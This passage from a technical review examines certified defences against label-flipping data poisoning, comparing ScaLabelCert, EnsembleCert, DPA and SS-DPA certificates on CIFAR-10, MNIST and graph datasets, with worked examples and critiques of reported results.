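where Qᵢ is the similarity between training example i and the test input. Training sets each αᵢ between 0 and a limit C, and a smaller C means stronger regularisation. Flipping a label changes its sign in the sum, but can also change all the α values. LabelCert therefore writes the conditions for a trained machine as constraints and has an optimisation program search over the flips and the α values together. The program has three yes-or-no variables per label, and its running time can grow exponentially. Sabanayagam and colleagues used only 10 or 20 labelled examples per class. Mohgaonkar and colleagues put the practical limit at a few hundred.

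Their own method, ScaLabelCert, avoids this search by regularising so strongly that the α values no longer depend on the labels. Write Qᵢⱼ for the similarity between training examples i and j. If

C(|Qᵢ₁| + … + |Qᵢₙ|) ≤ 1 for every i,

then raising any αᵢ never makes the training objective worse, whatever the labels are. Every αᵢ therefore equals C, and the score is proportional to the sum of yᵢQᵢ.

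As with the ridge scores, the best attack on such a sum flips the labels with the largest contributions first. Suppose the contributions are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1, which add up to 1.3. Flipping a label subtracts twice its contribution, so the first flip lowers the score to 0.3 and the second lowers it to −0.5, which changes the prediction. The prediction is therefore robust to any one flip, but not to two. This argument holds for kernel regression with any fixed regularisation penalty, because flipping labels doesn't change the label weights.

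With more than two classes, each class's score is the sum of the weights of the examples with that label. Relabelling an example with a positive weight from the winning class to a rival narrows the gap between them by twice its weight, and relabelling one from a third class to the rival narrows it by its weight. Sorting the labels by how much changing each one narrows the gap gives an exact certificate for a single model.

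EnsembleCert needs the number of flips required to make a model predict a particular class, which is harder to calculate. ScaLabelCert finds a lower bound by requiring that class to beat only the model's current prediction, rather than every other class, and an upper bound by constructing a successful attack. In the experiments, the two bounds led to nearly the same certificate for the ensemble.

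The infinitely wide neural network used for CIFAR-10 is only a linear model on SimCLR features, because it has one hidden layer and no activation function. Its NTK is proportional to the inner product of two images' features. With strong regularisation, a class's score is therefore the inner product of the test image's features with the sum of the features of all training images in that class. Training the classifier then only requires adding up the features for each of the ten classes.

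Subtracting a constant from every similarity might make this classifier more robust. Suppose each class has 5,000 training images, and a test image's average similarity is 0.6 to images in the winning class and 0.5 to images in the runner-up. The gap between the scores is 500. If the attacker can flip images with a similarity of 0.9, each flip closes the gap by 1.8, so about 280 flips are enough. Subtracting 0.5 from every similarity leaves the gap the same because the classes are equally large. If every similarity was originally within 0.4 of 0.5, each flip now closes the gap by at most 0.8, so the attacker needs at least 625. The proof still holds if the defender chooses the constant without using the labels.

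### Bounding the weights during training

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) presents a certificate for networks of ordinary width. It works with any model trained by gradient steps and also covers attacks on the inputs. The method keeps a lower and an upper limit for every weight, and every value the attack could produce must fall within them.

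At each training step, the method bounds each example's gradient over all weights within the current limits. It then adds the largest effect that r changed examples in the batch could have, and widens the limits accordingly. After training, it certifies a prediction if the predicted class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest possible score.

These limits can become much too wide. The method chooses the r most harmful examples separately for each weight, although a real attacker must use the same examples for all of them. It also allows r changes in every batch, although the attacker has only r in total. Wider limits on the weights then widen the bounds on the gradients at the next step, so the errors build up. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, the bounds become useless after a few steps, especially with many classes.

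On CIFAR-10, ScaLabelCert certified many more predictions than the other method at every setting tested, even though the other method's model was trained for only two passes over the data. Both methods used linear models on SimCLR features, but the models were not identical, so differences in training may explain some of the gap.

EnsembleCert can still use parameter bounds. The defender raises r until the bounds can no longer certify a model's vote, then treats that r as the number of label flips needed to move the model to any other class. Mohgaonkar and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 split into a few parts and certified substantially more robustness than counting votes does. They kept the experiment small because repeating the calculation for each r takes a lot of computation.

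### Fewer parts and stronger regularisation

EnsembleCert differs most from counting votes in ensembles with few parts. The table shows the median number of flips that EnsembleCert certifies for ensembles of kernel regression models.

| Data | Penalty λ | Parts | Median certified by EnsembleCert | Most that counting votes could certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10 | 219 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 1,000 | 173 | 500 |
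| MNIST | 0.1 | 12 | 356 | 6 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1,200 | 82 | 600 |

With weaker penalties the trend reversed, and at λ = 0.01 on CIFAR-10 the median grew almost in proportion to the number of parts. The reversal happened between λ = 1 and λ = 5. With strongly regularised support vector machines, the median stayed about the same on CIFAR-10 and MNIST 1 versus 7 until the two certificates met. On the full MNIST dataset, it fell sharply at first and then levelled off.

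A rough calculation explains why the number of parts can make so little difference. Suppose an attacker has to flip a fixed share s of a model's labels to change its vote. Each model has n/k labels, and with a nearly unanimous vote the attacker must change about k/2 models. The total is

(k/2) × s × (n/k) = sn/2,

which doesn't depend on k. The calculation stops working when a model has so few labels that one flip changes its vote, and EnsembleCert can then do no better than DPA.

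With weak regularisation, a few labels can dominate a model's prediction even if the model is trained on thousands. An attacker then needs to flip only a few labels to change the model's vote, whatever the size of its training set, so adding more models increases the certificate. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also suggest that weakly regularised models are closer to DPA's worst-case assumption.

The comparison between 10 and 1,000 parts is imperfect because it used the same λ for both. Kernel regression adds λ to a matrix of similarities whose largest eigenvalues grow roughly in proportion to the number of examples. Relative to the data, a λ of 100 is therefore about 100 times as strong a penalty for a part of 50 images as for one of 5,000. Some of the drop from 219 to 173 flips may come from this extra regularisation. A fairer test would choose the best λ for each number of parts.

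EnsembleCert also takes longer as the number of parts grows, mainly because of the knapsack calculation. On CIFAR-10, the average time per test image rose from 5 seconds with 50 parts to just under two minutes with 500. On MNIST, it ranged from 8 seconds to about four minutes. These averages come from batches of 100 images processed on CPUs. At the CIFAR-10 rates, certifying all 10,000 test images would take between 14 hours and two weeks. More processors would shorten this, since each image's calculation is independent.

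### The claim of 26.5% more flips

Mohgaonkar and colleagues report in their abstract that their method certifies up to 26.5% more flips than the existing approach on CIFAR-10, with 100 times fewer parts. The 26.5% is the difference between 219 flips for their method with 10 parts and 173 for the existing approach with 1,000. Both ensembles use the same kernel regression model with the same penalty.

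Levine and Feizi's SS-DPA ensemble certified a median of 392 flips in 2020. It also had 1,000 parts and used the same SimCLR features, but its linear classifiers were trained differently. The new ensemble certifies 44% fewer flips than SS-DPA did.

The two papers define the median differently. Correcting for this by leaving misclassified images out of the SS-DPA calculation could only raise its median above 392 and widen the gap. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026), a conference poster on the same work, instead defines the median over all test samples. Including misclassified samples would probably lower the median, because wrong predictions usually have narrow margins.

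The choice of classifier therefore mattered more than the choice of certificate. With 1,000 parts and the same features, SS-DPA's classifiers certified 2.3 times as many flips as the kernel regression models. On MNIST with 1,200 parts, the median was 485 flips for SS-DPA and 82 for kernel regression. EnsembleCert certified 356 flips with 12 parts, far more than 82 but still fewer than 485.

The experiments show that a small ensemble can be far more robust than its vote count suggests. The same could be true of SS-DPA's smaller ensembles. With 50 parts on CIFAR-10, SS-DPA certified only 25 flips, the most that counting votes allows. To overturn a nearly unanimous vote, an attacker must change about 25 models. If each model could withstand 15 flips among its 1,000 labels, the attacker would need about 400 flips, and 50 parts would be as good as 1,000 parts. No one has published a white-box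 certificate for these models.

### A single model against an ensemble

ScaLabelCert can also certify a single model trained on all the labels. In every comparison that Mohgaonkar and colleagues report, the single model was more robust than an ensemble of models of the same kind. On CIFAR-10, a single support vector machine kept a non-trivial certified accuracy up to about 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. On MNIST 1 versus 7, a single kernel regression model still had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at the attack size where the certified accuracy of the best ensemble, which had 10 parts, fell to zero.

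According to the poster, the single classifier is more robust on CIFAR-10 than any ensemble. This applies to ensembles of the same support vector machine. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also compare the single machine with Levine and Feizi's SS-DPA ensemble, which can't certify any test image beyond 500 flips. That ensemble may still do better against smaller attacks, since it certified just under half of all test images at 400 flips.

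An ensemble can be easier to attack than a single model for the same reason that a party can win most districts without winning most votes. Suppose 9,801 labels all support the winning class and have equal weight. A single model that adds them up changes its prediction after 4,901 flips. If the defender divides the labels equally among 99 such models, the attacker needs to change the predictions of only 50 models, which takes 50 flips each, or 2,500 in total.

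| Models | Labels per model | Flips needed to change the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,801 | 4,901 |
| 99 | 99 | 2,500 |
| 9,801 | 1 | 4,901 |

With one label per model, the vote is again a direct count of the labels, as in Levine and Feizi's experiment with two clusters. The most vulnerable ensembles fall between these two cases.

Partitioning helps when labels have very unequal weights. If ten labels supply more than half of a single model's score, flipping those ten changes the prediction. In an ensemble, the same ten flips can change at most ten votes. DPA limits every label's influence even if the defender doesn't know how the model uses the labels, which is an advantage with deep networks. Strongly regularised kernel models already limit each label's influence, so partitioning them mainly makes them easier to attack.

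Mohgaonkar and colleagues did not compare the ensemble with a single kernel regression model on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, because the table of similarities between all the training images would take too much computation. For the linear network they used on this dataset, the defender can avoid this table with the equivalent ridge formula given earlier, which takes little computation with 512 features. The greedy method would then give an exact certificate, showing whether the single model also beats the ensemble's median of 219.

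### Smoothed models inside each part

EnsembleCert can combine partitioning with randomized smoothing by training one of Rosenfeld and colleagues' smoothed linear classifiers on each part. For each model and each rival class, the defender bounds the probability that random label noise would make the rival score higher, and converts this bound into a number of label flips. The knapsack calculation then combines these numbers.

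On CIFAR-10, this certified substantially more flips than counting the smoothed models' votes. But a single smoothed model trained on all the labels again had much higher certified accuracy than the ensemble. Dividing the labels therefore reduced the robustness that could be certified, even though each part had its own smoothing certificate.

The size of these certificates is uncertain, because the code may use the two-class radius formula that the appendix prints. Every smoothing radius would then be too large by a factor that depends on the noise rate:

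| Noise rate q | Printed radius divided by the ten-class radius |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 |

At q = 0.01, a model that appears to withstand 30 flips would then have a valid certificate for only 20. The error would also affect the ensemble's certificate, because the number of flips each attack needs is calculated by adding up these radii. It would inflate both certificates by about the same factor, so the single model's would probably still be larger. The gain over counting votes would be smaller than reported, because a vote count doesn't depend on the formula.

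The appendix also describes the radius as the number of flips required to change a model's prediction. If a model withstands r flips, changing its prediction takes at least r + 1, so this mistake would make the certificate too small by up to one flip per attacked model. The mistake partly offsets the other error when the radii are small, but matters little when they are large.

For this kind of model, the defender doesn't need a smoothing formula. With a fixed penalty, Rosenfeld and colleagues' multi-class algorithm predicts the same class as ridge regression without noise. Flipping the most influential labels first therefore gives the exact certificate for a single model and tight bounds on the flip counts that EnsembleCert needs. This method would avoid both errors and also certify any robustness that the smoothing bound misses.

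### Networks of finite width

ScaLabelCert's certificates are exact for kernel machines and infinitely wide networks, but a real network's predictions can differ from both. If the narrowest layer has w units, the difference in outputs is at most on the order of

ln(w)/√w,

with a probability that approaches 1 as w grows. This bound shrinks slowly. Going from 1,000 units to a million reduces it by a factor of only about 16, and the unspecified constant in front could be large.

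Even a small difference between a finite network and the kernel machine can matter at the edge of the certified radius. The calculation finds the largest number of flips that leaves the kernel machine's score on the right side of zero, so the worst attack within that radius may leave the score very close to zero. A finite network trained on the same labels could then predict the other class. The network's output can deviate from the kernel machine's in either direction, so the certificate may overestimate the network's robustness, although Sabanayagam and colleagues call it "incomplete" for such networks, meaning that it underestimates robustness.

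A defender who knew an upper limit on the difference could correct for this by counting the flips needed to bring the score down to that limit instead of zero. But the certificate would be smaller, and the theory doesn't provide a limit precise enough to use.

The simpler solution is to deploy the kernel machine itself, since its certificate doesn't depend on any approximation. For the strongly regularised CIFAR-10 classifier, the defender stores ten sums of features for prediction, plus the training features and labels for certification. But the defender gives up whatever accuracy a trained network would add. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that accuracy stays competitive under strong regularisation, but acknowledge that strong regularisation may not be the best setting for clean data.

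Their experiment with finite-width base classifiers doesn't fill this gap for deep networks, because it used linear classifiers and the looser parameter bounds. The convolutional networks in Levine and Feizi's MNIST ensemble learn new features from the labels in each part. No published white-box certificate gives a useful figure for how many label flips it takes to change such a network's prediction.

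### One attack on the whole test set

DPA's certificate also assumes that the attacker can choose a different set of flips for each test input. Sabanayagam and colleagues measured the effect of this assumption by extending LabelCert to whole test sets. Like the certificate for bagged ensembles, their collective certificate bounds how many predictions a single attack can change.

The collective certificate was tested on graph neural networks, which classify the members of a network using both their features and their links. On a two-class version of Cora-ML with 20 labelled papers, the usual certificate, which allows a separate attack for each paper, certified no predictions against four label flips for any of the graph networks. The collective certificate showed that more than 40% of predictions would stay the same under any single attack of that size. These percentages include all unchanged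 predictions, whether or not they are correct.

The share of surviving predictions then stayed almost constant as the attack grew. For two of the networks, it fell by only 0.8 percentage points between four and five flips. Sabanayagam and colleagues saw similar plateaus on other datasets but do not know what causes them.

Partitioned ensembles gain from the same idea. Ooi, in a project at Imperial College London, calculated collective certificates for DPA, finite aggregation and run-off voting on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a German traffic sign dataset. These certificates covered up to 14% more test samples than ordinary DPA certificates. The framework can also use bounds on the individual models, so a defender can drop both of DPA's pessimistic assumptions at once.

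A collective certificate guarantees how many predictions will withstand an attack, but not which ones. Like the older bounds on average accuracy, it doesn't guarantee that any particular user's result is safe from an attacker.
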